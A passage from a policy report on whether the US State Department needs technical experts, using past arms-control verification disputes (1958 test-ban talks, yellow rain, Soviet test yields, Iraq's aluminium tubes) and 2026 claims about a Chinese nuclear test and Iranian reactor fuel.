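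The same objection applies to many diplomats, because Foreign Service officers change posts every two or three years. A two-year fellow may stay as long as they do. Wulf contrasted a Foreign Service officer who had arrived the year before with a civil servant who had worked in one area for 20 years. A fellow knows the department no better than that new officer does. Fellows therefore do the least harm, and probably the most good, in an office with a long-serving civil servant who can teach them how the department works and remember what they found. An office that has lost 9 or 10 of its 14 staff may have nobody left to do that.

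If the Jefferson scheme stays closed, the department will also have fewer consultants who could fill part of the gap. Former fellows' consulting arrangements last four to five years, so the last of them would end about five years after the final group left the department.

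## What past verification disputes show

Four older disputes give some evidence of whether a specialist in or near the diplomatic office changes how a dispute turns out, which staffing records can't show. Governments have since released documents about these disputes, and scholars have had time to argue over who was right. They concern the policing of a nuclear test ban in 1958, an accusation of toxin warfare in 1981, the size of Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s, and Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes before the 2003 war.

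### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests while the United States was preparing a new series. President Eisenhower proposed in response that experts from both sides study how to police a test ban. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) write that the State Department drafted the decisive letter without consulting the Pentagon or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had thought Soviet acceptance extremely unlikely, but Khrushchev accepted eleven days later.

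According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the three American members of the Western team were an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. The State Department sent three fairly junior advisers, including the 33-year-old officer in charge of disarmament affairs. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat as a full member. Dulles told reporters he did not expect the American scientists to need political guidance.

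No monitoring network could detect every explosion, so someone had to decide how large a secret test the United States could tolerate. The administration never chose a figure, which left the decision to the scientists in Geneva. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. The head of the British delegation suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, enough to identify 90 percent of five-kiloton explosions, and both sides agreed. Between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year would still need on-site inspection.

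The scientists won three political concessions from Moscow, according to Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the American team. The Soviet side accepted sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 staffed posts on its territory, and the principle of inspection. Scoville concluded in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that Moscow had no present intention of testing in secret.

But the agreed system was based on data from a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, fired in Nevada in September 1957. The panel behind the original American position had no seismologist. When its chairman, the physicist Hans Bethe, briefed the National Security Council, about five of the 45 minutes of discussion went to detection. The Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a ban, announced that the blast had not been detected more than 250 miles away. Scientists protested, and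 the commission corrected the distance to about 2,300 miles.

A State Department official could have seen without a physics degree that the evidence on detecting underground tests was thin. In June 1958, shortly before the Geneva conference opened, a Senate subcommittee published answers from 35 seismologists and other earth scientists about detecting such tests. Some thought detection was possible, and others thought nobody could yet say. Anyone who had read the answers could have asked how much one explosion proved. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that effective supervision of a ban was technically possible.

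Within months the experts' figures were out of date. New American tests that October produced weaker signals than expected, and scientists lowered Rainier's estimated magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Even this small reduction mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones. In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet side that the number of unidentified earthquakes resembling a five-kiloton explosion was at least ten times the earlier estimate. The chief American negotiator later wrote that the news "spread a pall over the negotiations".

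### Weapons scientists and the big hole

The second setback came from Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore and opposed a test ban. Teller asked scientists there and at RAND, a research organization with military clients, to look for ways to cheat. They considered setting off a bomb inside a porous container like an eggshell, or in one that would expand like a lung. The idea they kept was decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in an underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a large enough cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of several hundred.

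Latter had written against a ban in a book with Teller, so a diplomat had good reason to be suspicious. Bethe, who favored a ban, had told the Geneva conference that a cavity would not help. Yet Bethe accepted the theory when Latter presented it to the president's science advisers in early 1959, and both men signed a panel report in March. The panel's chairman, Berkner, wrote in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that a well-designed chamber could weaken the signal at least tenfold, and in principle much more. He asked for experiments because nobody knew how cracks in the rock would affect the result. Experiments with chemical explosives soon confirmed the principle, according to RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions*.

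Latter was right about the physics, but it was less clear that a government could use the method in practice. The chairman of a later presidential panel wrote in Forum on Physics & Society that the theory was "undeniably correct", but that a cheat would still have to dig a cavity more than a hundred metres across without anyone noticing. The US government kept the idea secret until December 1959, partly to avoid teaching it to the Soviet Union. For most of that year, public debate focused on earthquake data, while insiders worried more about cavities.

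When American and Soviet scientists met again in late 1959, they split on national lines. They had the same records of the new explosions but drew different lines through them. If M is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, the rival formulas were:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected magnitude 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Barth explains that monitors would have to pick out such a test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year if the American figure was right, and from about 3,000 if the Soviet one was. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was mostly about small tests, which would be the easiest to hide. A diplomat could check this arithmetic by hand, but choosing between the formulas was harder because it depended on which recording stations to leave out.

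Neither side in the test-ban dispute was entirely right. By 1962 the Americans had found that they had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes, because they had extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936. Their figure for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4 fell from about 600 to 170. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even without the proposed network. By then the 1963 treaty had banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, partly because leaders thought seismology was inadequate.

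Jacobson and Stein's lessons bear on all three views of the department's problem. They thought that access to another agency's scientists was not enough, because people absorb the outlook of the agency they work for. They praised ACDA for having its own scientific advisers, which the State Department had lacked, but they considered President Kennedy's determination to get a treaty more important than the new agency. They also warned that scientists who stayed long at the State Department would lose touch with their field. They proposed a national scientific institute, perhaps an enlarged Bureau of Standards, that would lend people to agencies like State for short periods. That bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

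### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces of using poisons made from fungi against villagers and rebels in Southeast Asia. Witnesses had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft. Tucker (2001) lists the evidence as refugees' accounts, interrogations of defectors and prisoners, secret intelligence, and leaves with yellow spots that contained fungal toxins. The amounts and mixtures of toxins seemed too unusual to be natural. Secretaries of State Alexander Haig and George Shultz reported the charge to Congress in 1982, according to EBSCO's *Yellow Rain Hearing*.

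A careful outsider could see that the high toxin levels in the physical evidence meant little without measurements of ordinary leaves from the same region. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and several colleagues made that comparison. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, they found that toxin concentrations were not significantly higher on the spotted leaves than on other plants in Southeast Asia. The spots were also full of pollen, which would be a very poor way to spread poison. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a giant Asian honey bee has digested the protein inside, and Meselson concluded that yellow rain was bee droppings.

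Meselson knew little about bees, but he knew which specialist to consult and what would disprove his theory. In a September 1983 letter, he asked whether Asian honey bees defecate at the same time, how far from the nest the droppings land, and whether the pattern changes with the season (Meselson 1983). If the bees did not defecate together, they could not have produced a shower.

According to the Wikipedia article *Yellow rain*, the government replied that the enemy had added the pollen on purpose to help the body retain the toxins. If so, someone would have had to gather large quantities of pollen that bees had already digested. Since the pollen came from Southeast Asian plants, the Soviet Union would have had to import it and then send it back as a weapon.

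*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) was based on declassified files from the government's own investigators. According to Time's summary of the article, the American team sent to Southeast Asia had found no proof of such warfare, and some witnesses had retracted their stories. Meselson was defending his own theory, but the files are stronger evidence because they came from the side he was criticizing. The administration had included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance, in 1984, and repeated it as late as 1987.

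The bee theory explains the spots, but it cannot prove that nobody used a chemical weapon in Laos or Cambodia, and Tucker noted in 2001 that the United States had never withdrawn its charge. Washington also had good reason to distrust Moscow, which was running a large, illegal biological weapons programme at the time, as Russia's president admitted in 1992. But the department had presented leaf samples as proof of a particular crime, and on that point the outside scientists had a much stronger case. They persuaded other scientists but did not change the official finding. Once two secretaries of state had made the accusation to Congress, an official who wanted to withdraw it would have needed more than scientific evidence.

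### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they would observe the treaty, though neither had ratified it. American estimates then put some Soviet tests in Kazakhstan at around 300 kilotons. According to *Nuclear Test Detection*, from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, the Reagan administration refused in 1982 to resume talks on a full test ban, citing problems with verification, and officials suspected that Moscow had broken the limit.

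Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield (Y) from its magnitude (M) with a formula of the same kind as the two from 1959, M = a + b log Y. They set the constants a and b using explosions of known yield. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada but not those of tests in Kazakhstan. They measured magnitude from compressional waves, which travel deep through the earth. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the older, colder rock beneath Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb produces a higher measured magnitude in Kazakhstan.

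An example with round but realistic numbers shows how large the error can be. In this example, a = 4.1 and b = 0.75 for Nevada, and readings from Kazakhstan are 0.35 higher.

- A 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 4.1 + 0.75 × log 150, or about 5.73.
- The same test in Kazakhstan registers about 6.08.
- An analyst who applies the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 4.1) ÷ 0.75 = 2.64, so Y is about 440 kilotons.

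A test exactly at the limit looks almost three times too big.

| Difference in magnitude that the analyst ignores | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.1 | about 200 |
| 0.2 | about 280 |
| 0.3 | about 380 |
| 0.4 | about 510 |

An error of less than a quarter of a unit in seismic magnitude is enough to double a yield estimate from 150 kilotons to 300. The seismologist Lynn Sykes recalled in an interview with The Verge that people had claimed Soviet yields in the same range, of 350 or even 450 kilotons.

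The Carter administration introduced a correction for geology in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated this as a political favor to Moscow and quoted an unnamed expert who said that the government had adjusted its criteria to keep Soviet tests under the limit. The suspicion had some basis, since a government that wants a treaty to survive has a motive to adopt a correction that makes violations disappear. The critics needed a way to test the correction against something other than the disputed magnitudes.

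Seismologists could also estimate Soviet test yields from surface waves, which travel through the outer layers of the earth and lose much less energy to the hot rock below than compressional waves do. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used them to measure the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982. They chose explosions that had released little of the strain stored in the surrounding rock, since that strain produces waves of its own. With those yields they recalibrated the formula for compressional waves and confirmed a large difference between Nevada and Central Asia. Sykes concluded that the Soviet Union had not broken the limit on test yields. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the false charges of cheating on neglected geology.

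These scientists had political opinions too. Sykes wanted a full test ban, and the US Geological Survey seismologist who wrote *Lies that stopped a test ban* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists plainly had little patience with the officials on the other side. But they published their methods, and anyone with seismic records could repeat the work. The Bulletin article said that no analysis supporting the officials had ever passed scientific review.

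Even with the bias corrected, an estimate could be far too high or too low, at one time by almost a factor of two. This imprecision was the government's better argument. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, argued that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough to verify the treaty. It described an American alternative called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the explosion and would therefore require American technicians at the Soviet test site. Critics could see the demand for access as a pretext for delay, but in 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to a trial, the Joint Verification Experiment.

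*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) found that the negotiations, which ended in 1990, produced new procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. Van Der Vink and Paine also thought the talks had shown how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends. During this dispute, the Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress a second source of advice. Its study separated the question of how accurately yields could be measured from whether the Soviet Union had complied. Congress closed the office in 1995.

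### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for uranium centrifuges, but centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought they were bodies for artillery rockets.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* summarizes the Energy Department's reasons. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as ones Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had also built and tested better centrifuges than these tubes would allow. Building centrifuges on this scale would also require hundreds of thousands of other specialized parts, which nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy.

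A manufacturer's price quote contradicted one of the CIA's arguments about the tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Iraq had agreed to pay an unusually high price for them, a sign that the regime valued them. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* recounts that the Energy Department had already asked an American manufacturer for a quote, which was higher than Iraq's price.

The State Department's INR sided with the Energy Department over the tubes, but drew a better conclusion from the technical work than the Energy Department did. The Energy Department's intelligence office rejected the centrifuge theory but still accepted that Iraq was trying to revive its nuclear programme, according to the archive entry for the US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002). INR saw that the tubes were central to that wider argument, which was weak without them. It called the available evidence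 "inadequate to support such a judgment", in a passage reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment. Brookings gives INR too little credit in saying that its analysts added little new thought but had the sense to defer to the experts.

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment, included INR's view. In the *Key Judgments* (2002), the majority wrote that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. INR's alternative view came at the end.

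The CIA had borrowed experts of its own. An account from the agency's side, published by National Review, describes a team from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges and thought the tubes were best suited to nuclear use. According to the account, the Energy Department's representative at a decisive meeting was not a technical expert and could not explain the department's position convincingly. The CIA had an obvious interest in that story, since its own conclusion was wrong. If the story is true, the Energy Department had the right analysis but sent someone who could not defend it.

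Officials outside the intelligence agencies had other ways to check. International centrifuge experts advising the IAEA had independently reached the same conclusion as the Energy Department. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group, had publicized the dissent in 2002, after senior officials spoke as if nobody disagreed. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee also found that the evidence pointed to conventional rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

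The dissent nevertheless changed little. President Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the State and Energy view, according to National Journal (2006). Secretary of State Colin Powell knew about the controversy, and the IAEA had briefed him on its own disagreement with the CIA. He still made the tubes central to the nuclear part of the American case at the United Nations, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes. INR reports directly to the Secretary, so a higher position in the department would not have helped its dissent.

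### Comparing the four

| Dispute | Who supplied the first analysis | What they wanted | Who could check it | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing a test ban, 1958 | Western and Soviet scientists | Mixed views in the West; Moscow wanted a ban | Weapons scientists and other seismologists | Sceptics about the early data and the physics of cavities; optimists about how seismology would improve |
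| Yellow rain, 1981 | American officials, using laboratory tests and interviews | To expose Soviet cheating | University scientists and American field investigators | The outside scientists, on the leaf samples |
| Soviet yields, 1980s | American government analysts | Critics of the treaty wanted tougher verification or no ban | University and government seismologists | The seismologists, on the bias |
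| Aluminium tubes, 2002 | CIA analysts | To avoid missing a bomb programme; the White House wanted support for war | The Energy Department, INR and the IAEA's advisers | The Energy Department on the tubes; INR on the wider conclusion |

In all four cases, the people who corrected the first analysis had not produced it and could examine the evidence themselves. Few of them were neutral. Latter opposed a test ban and Sykes supported one, yet each was right on the technical point at issue. A diplomat who dismissed every interested witness would have ignored both. Bethe's acceptance of a theory that hurt his own cause was a more useful sign than whether a witness had an interest. Jacobson and Stein recommended letting policymakers watch experts with opposing views question each other, and Bethe's change of mind is a good reason to do so.

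The department also needs someone who can use a second analysis. INR needed analysts who could recognize the better argument and see which conclusion depended on it, but not a centrifuge laboratory. In 1958 the department apparently had nobody in that role, although the seismologists' doubts were in print. These examples support having a few technically able people close to the diplomats. They give less support to a large scientific staff, since no State Department scientist did the decisive technical work in any of the four cases. However, the department employed few scientists who could have done it, so the cases can't show what a larger staff would have achieved.

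Timing also mattered. Latter's theory arrived after Eisenhower had endorsed the experts' system, and the bee explanation came about two years after the accusation. Officials had a sound second opinion before the main decision only in the case of the tubes, and they went ahead anyway. That is good evidence for the view that the real shortage is authority, but it is only one decision, by a president who may already have made up his mind about war.

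The four cases cannot show how often American technical claims are wrong, because they are famous for having gone wrong or for having been argued over for years. Historians have less reason to write about sound claims that other governments quietly accepted. Three of the four also involve accusations that went too far, which makes scepticism look wiser than it sometimes is. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come much closer to a bomb than American agencies had estimated, as CBS News recalled, and analysts who remembered that mistake had a reason to fear the tubes.

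## Two nuclear claims tested in 2026

Diplomats have to judge new claims within days, without the files that governments eventually opened on the older disputes. In February 2026 American officials negotiating or speaking in Geneva relied on claims that China had secretly tested a nuclear device in 2020 and that Iran was stockpiling fuel at a research reactor as a step towards a bomb. Outsiders soon tried to check both claims. A nuclear engineer presented much of the case against China, while the claim about Iran came from an envoy who had made his career in real estate.

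### What DiNanno alleged

In his speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February, DiNanno accused China of conducting a hidden test on 22 June 2020 and said it had been preparing tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". The two claims need different evidence, because seismic records can help show whether something exploded that day but not what the Chinese army planned to do next.

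The wording also made it easy to assume that the 2020 explosion had a yield of hundreds of tons. Michael Gordon of The Wall Street Journal noticed that DiNanno had not said so. Gordon asked Yeaw about it on 17 February, according to the transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). Yeaw replied that it was impossible to tell the yield and that he had nothing to add about the larger tests. Any desk officer could have found the gap before the speech by reading one sentence closely, as Gordon did.

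The charge went further than the department's earlier judgements. Liang notes that its 2019 compliance report said China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not find a violation. The stronger charge was also useful to DiNanno, who cited Russian and Chinese testing to explain President Trump's statement that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Beijing called the accusation a pretext for new American tests. Both governments had a motive to distort the facts, so a third country had good reason to look for evidence from another source.

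### Yeaw's training and Yeaw's evidence

Yeaw had about as much technical training as could be expected of an assistant secretary. He is a former intelligence analyst with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. He had also been a professor and the first chief scientist of the Air Force command that runs American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. He told the Hudson audience that he had examined the data himself and agreed with the government's assessment.

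His most useful contribution was the exact time of the tremor, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, had already searched public seismic data for that day and found no sign of an explosive test near the site, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). Seismologists found the signal once they knew which minute to examine.

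Yeaw ruled out mining because mines usually fire many charges in rapid sequence, and he saw a single explosion. He also said the signal was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, agreed that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion. But he told NPR that this weak signal from a single station could still have come from a natural event. NORSAR could not determine the precise location, and it could neither confirm nor refute the American accusation.

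Yeaw went well beyond the evidence when he said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the explosion had been supercritical. A supercritical explosion involves a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, but a seismometer records only ground motion, which chemical explosives can produce in much the same way. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few to several tons of chemical explosive could have caused the tremor. He considered none of the evidence released so far unique to a nuclear explosion.

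American scientists use this resemblance. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The agency could hardly substitute chemical explosives for nuclear ones if the two were easy to tell apart on a seismogram. Yeaw's degree was in how chain reactions work, and the mistake concerned seismology, so a colleague with different training might have caught it.

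The US government may have better evidence than it has released. Science's report lists several kinds that would help, including radioactive particles collected by aircraft, intercepted conversations between Chinese weapons scientists, and pictures of a vessel built to contain the blast. American officials have not said whether they have any of these for the 2020 event. When a Japanese reporter asked whether the conclusion depended more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence, Yeaw repeated the time and magnitude and encouraged other countries' seismologists to look at the data. By 17 February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

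### What independent checks found

The test-ban treaty's organization, the CTBTO, made two statements that sounded quite different. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test (Floyd, 2026). Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna cited this to dispute the accusation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). After Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd reported the two very small events of uncertain cause (Floyd, 2026).

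The first statement gave the network's threshold as about 500 tons, so it did not rule out a Chinese test of 20 or 200 tons. An American diplomat could have pointed out this weakness in the ambassador's argument without using secret information. The same threshold also meant that the network could not prove the American charge.

Floyd's second statement also raised a question for the Americans, because Yeaw had spoken of "a singular explosion" and the organization found two events twelve seconds apart. Two small earthquakes can occur in quick succession, and an explosion can also produce a second tremor when its cavity collapses. The coordinates Floyd gave are about 59 kilometres apart, much too far for an explosion and the collapse of its cavity. Locations for such weak events are uncertain, so the distance does not rule out a collapse. But an official preparing to defend the charge should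 have asked which event had a magnitude of 2.75 and what had caused the other.

Satellite images were no more decisive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change in the northern tunnel area. China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in this area without leaving a visible mark. Workers could also have finished digging a cavity before the first image was taken. Rodgers and Bermudez called their findings inconclusive and noted that American intelligence agencies had many more sources.

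The later seismic analysis is Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation*. Cross-correlation compares new recordings with those of known past events, and a match can reveal a tremor too faint for ordinary methods. Kitov writes that the technique can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. Using 76 past events as templates, Kitov searched an area of roughly 780 by 750 kilometres. The search covered three days of data because news reports of the accusation had not made the time clear.

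The program found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which Kitov took as a sign of open-pit mining and other industry. Only one event was strong enough to appear in the treaty organization's reviewed list. It occurred at 10:38, 80 minutes after the alleged test, and Kitov considered it too strong to be mistaken for a test. It is apparently the same tremor, about 200 kilometres from the test site, that Rodgers and Bermudez found in American records.

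Kitov's results are automatic detections that no analyst had reviewed, and the paper does not single out the 9:18 signal. The detections show that small tremors are common in the region, at about ten a day. Finding one on the date DiNanno named is therefore weak evidence by itself, although a signal from near the test site with an explosion-like pattern is stronger evidence.

China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that outsiders mostly cannot use. Paul Richards, a Columbia University geophysicist, told Science that the network's records could settle the dispute and proposed encouraging Beijing to share the relevant data. American diplomats could make that request without revealing any intelligence, and a refusal would weaken China's denial somewhat.

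### How large could the explosion have been?

Decoupling works because an explosion in a large cavity pushes less hard on the rock. A bomb packed tightly into a tunnel or shaft crushes and cracks the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so its pressure is much lower and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The United States tried the method with a nuclear device in the Sterling test, in a Mississippi salt dome.

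One can start interpreting a magnitude of 2.75 by assuming there was no cavity. For explosions in hard, stable rock, seismologists widely use the formula M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The formula matches the earlier example for tests in Kazakhstan.

- log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −2.27
- Y = 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5.4 tons of TNT

The formula is based on data from much larger explosions, so its slope of 0.75 may be wrong for such a small one. With a slope of 1, log Y is −1.70 and the yield is 20 tons. The experts' estimates differ by a similar amount. Wright estimated a few to several tons of chemical explosive, while Dando thought a nuclear test of this magnitude would be perhaps tens of tons. An official who used the American formula from 1959, M = 3.65 + log Y, would get about 126 tons. Scientists based that formula on tests in Nevada,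 so using it here would repeat the error that led to exaggerated estimates of Soviet yields.

If the explosion took place in a cavity, its true yield is the apparent yield multiplied by the decoupling factor. The factors for rock and salt come from the National Academies' 2012 study of the test-ban treaty. Kitov gives the range for tunnel-like cavities, which muffle an explosion less than round ones.

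| Setting | Decoupling factor | Yield if the signal looks like 5.4 tons | Yield if it looks like 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock, no cavity | 1 | 5.4 tons | 20 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 27 to 54 tons | 100 to 200 tons |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 | about 110 to 220 tons | 400 to 800 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | about 380 tons | 1,400 tons |

Yeaw was therefore right that the yield could not be determined from the magnitude alone, since the largest figure in the table is about 260 times the smallest. Which row applies depends partly on the geology, and published accounts disagree about it. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as built into a salt lake and suitable for decoupling. But Liang describes past tests in granite, which makes a factor of 20 to 40 the better starting assumption. The factor of 70 is also the highest on record, so it is closer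 to a limit than to a typical result.

The yield also affects how worried a government should be. The Academies found that tests below 100 tons could help a country check a weapon's safety and develop simple low-yield devices. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it improve its weapon designs and prove that compact warheads work. The same seismic signal is consistent with a yield in either range.

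A small explosion packed in rock and a larger one in a cavity can produce the same seismic magnitude, so magnitude alone cannot show that China used decoupling. DiNanno's claim about decoupling must depend on other evidence, which the government has not released. Without such evidence, officials could explain almost any weak signal near a test site as a large test in a good enough cavity.

A cavity would, however, leave other traces. Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, or about 33,500 cubic metres. If the volume rises in proportion to the yield, a 220-ton test would need about 7,000 cubic metres, roughly three Olympic swimming pools. Workers would have to dispose of the excavated rock. Kitov also warns that gas from the explosion can escape through cracks in hard rock, which would make the test easy to discover even if its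 seismic signal was hidden. Older satellite images and air samples might therefore be more useful than further study of the seismogram.

Even proof of a nuclear chain reaction would not settle whether the treaty had been broken. Liang writes that the countries that negotiated the treaty all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Lewis points out that the text does not define an explosion, and thinks China and Russia may believe it permits very small ones. On the public evidence alone, the case fits the State Department's category of "concern", which covers uncertain facts or law, better than "violation". The classified evidence may justify a stronger finding, but a foreign diplomat who has not seen it has to take that on trust.

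### The reactor fuel in Tehran

President Trump's special envoy Steve Witkoff and son-in-law Jared Kushner met the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva on 26 February. Oman, which was mediating, reported "substantial progress", and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

Witkoff described the talks to reporters in background briefings that day and on 3 March. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) is the main public examination of his account. Davenport directs nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, which obtained recordings and transcripts of the briefings. The association had not seen Iran's written proposal and relied on descriptions from officials who knew its contents.

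By those descriptions, Iran offered to stop enriching uranium for several years. It would then enrich to as much as 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to make fuel for research reactors. It would not stockpile enriched uranium gas, and it would accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to the 90 percent normally used in weapons.

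Witkoff was most suspicious of the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s and which makes isotopes for medicine. He said that Iran was keeping seven to eight years' worth of fuel there, and that the only other use for it was "to bring it towards a weapons-grade enrichment level". He dismissed the medical purpose as a "complete and false pretense".

His figure for the supply was right. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 45.5 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent in fuel assemblies for the reactor, which uses about 5 to 7 kilograms a year. That would last about 6.5 to 9.1 years. Davenport agrees that this was more than the reactor strictly needed. But Iran had struggled to obtain fuel in the past, which gave it an ordinary reason to keep a reserve.

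The conclusion Witkoff drew from the figure was much weaker. A common estimate is that one bomb requires 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

- The reactor fuel contains 45.5 × 0.20 = 9.1 kilograms of uranium-235.
- The bomb material contains 25 × 0.90 = 22.5 kilograms.

The fuel therefore held only about 40 percent of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb. Iran would have needed at least 112.5 kilograms of such fuel, and more in practice, because enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 behind. By the same calculation, Iran's stocks of uranium gas, which the IAEA estimated as of 13 June 2025, were the greater danger.

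| Material | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Bomb equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, 20 percent | 45.5 kg | 9.1 kg | 0.4 |
| Gas, up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.6 |
| Gas, up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 11.8 |
| Gas, up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 13.4 |

The 60 percent stock held about 29 times as much uranium-235 as the reactor fuel that worried Witkoff. It was also much closer to weapons grade and already a gas, the form that centrifuges use. To enrich the reactor fuel further, Iran would first have had to turn the solid assemblies back into gas, and Israel had destroyed Iran's conversion plant in June 2025. The table describes Iran's stocks before that summer's attacks. Nobody outside Iran knew for certain where all the gas was afterwards, which was a serious reason to worry about Iran, but not about the reactor.

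Public records show that Witkoff made other mistakes. He said that Iran was enriching uranium at the reactor, which has no enrichment plant, and that the IAEA had been unable to inspect anything in Iran since the June attacks. But the agency had inspected part of the reactor site on 22 December 2025 and reported no concerns. He also called Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan "industrial reactors", but none of them is one, and Natanz and Fordow are enrichment plants.

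Witkoff had better grounds for disliking Iran's request to enrich to 20 percent. He noted correctly that this was more than five times the 3.67 percent limit in the 2015 agreement. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also called it "a lot of enrichment". But Witkoff said that the higher level would cut two months from the time Iran needed to make bomb material, and Davenport could not tell how he calculated this. The time saved depends partly on how much enriched gas Iran starts with, and Iran had offered not to accumulate any.

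Davenport did not think the proposal was good enough either. It did not make clear how the steps would fit together, and the negotiators had not discussed monitoring in detail. A specialist could have rejected it as a final agreement for those reasons but still treated it as a first offer. Witkoff instead seems to have taken the spare fuel as evidence of bad faith and then judged the rest of the proposal on that basis.

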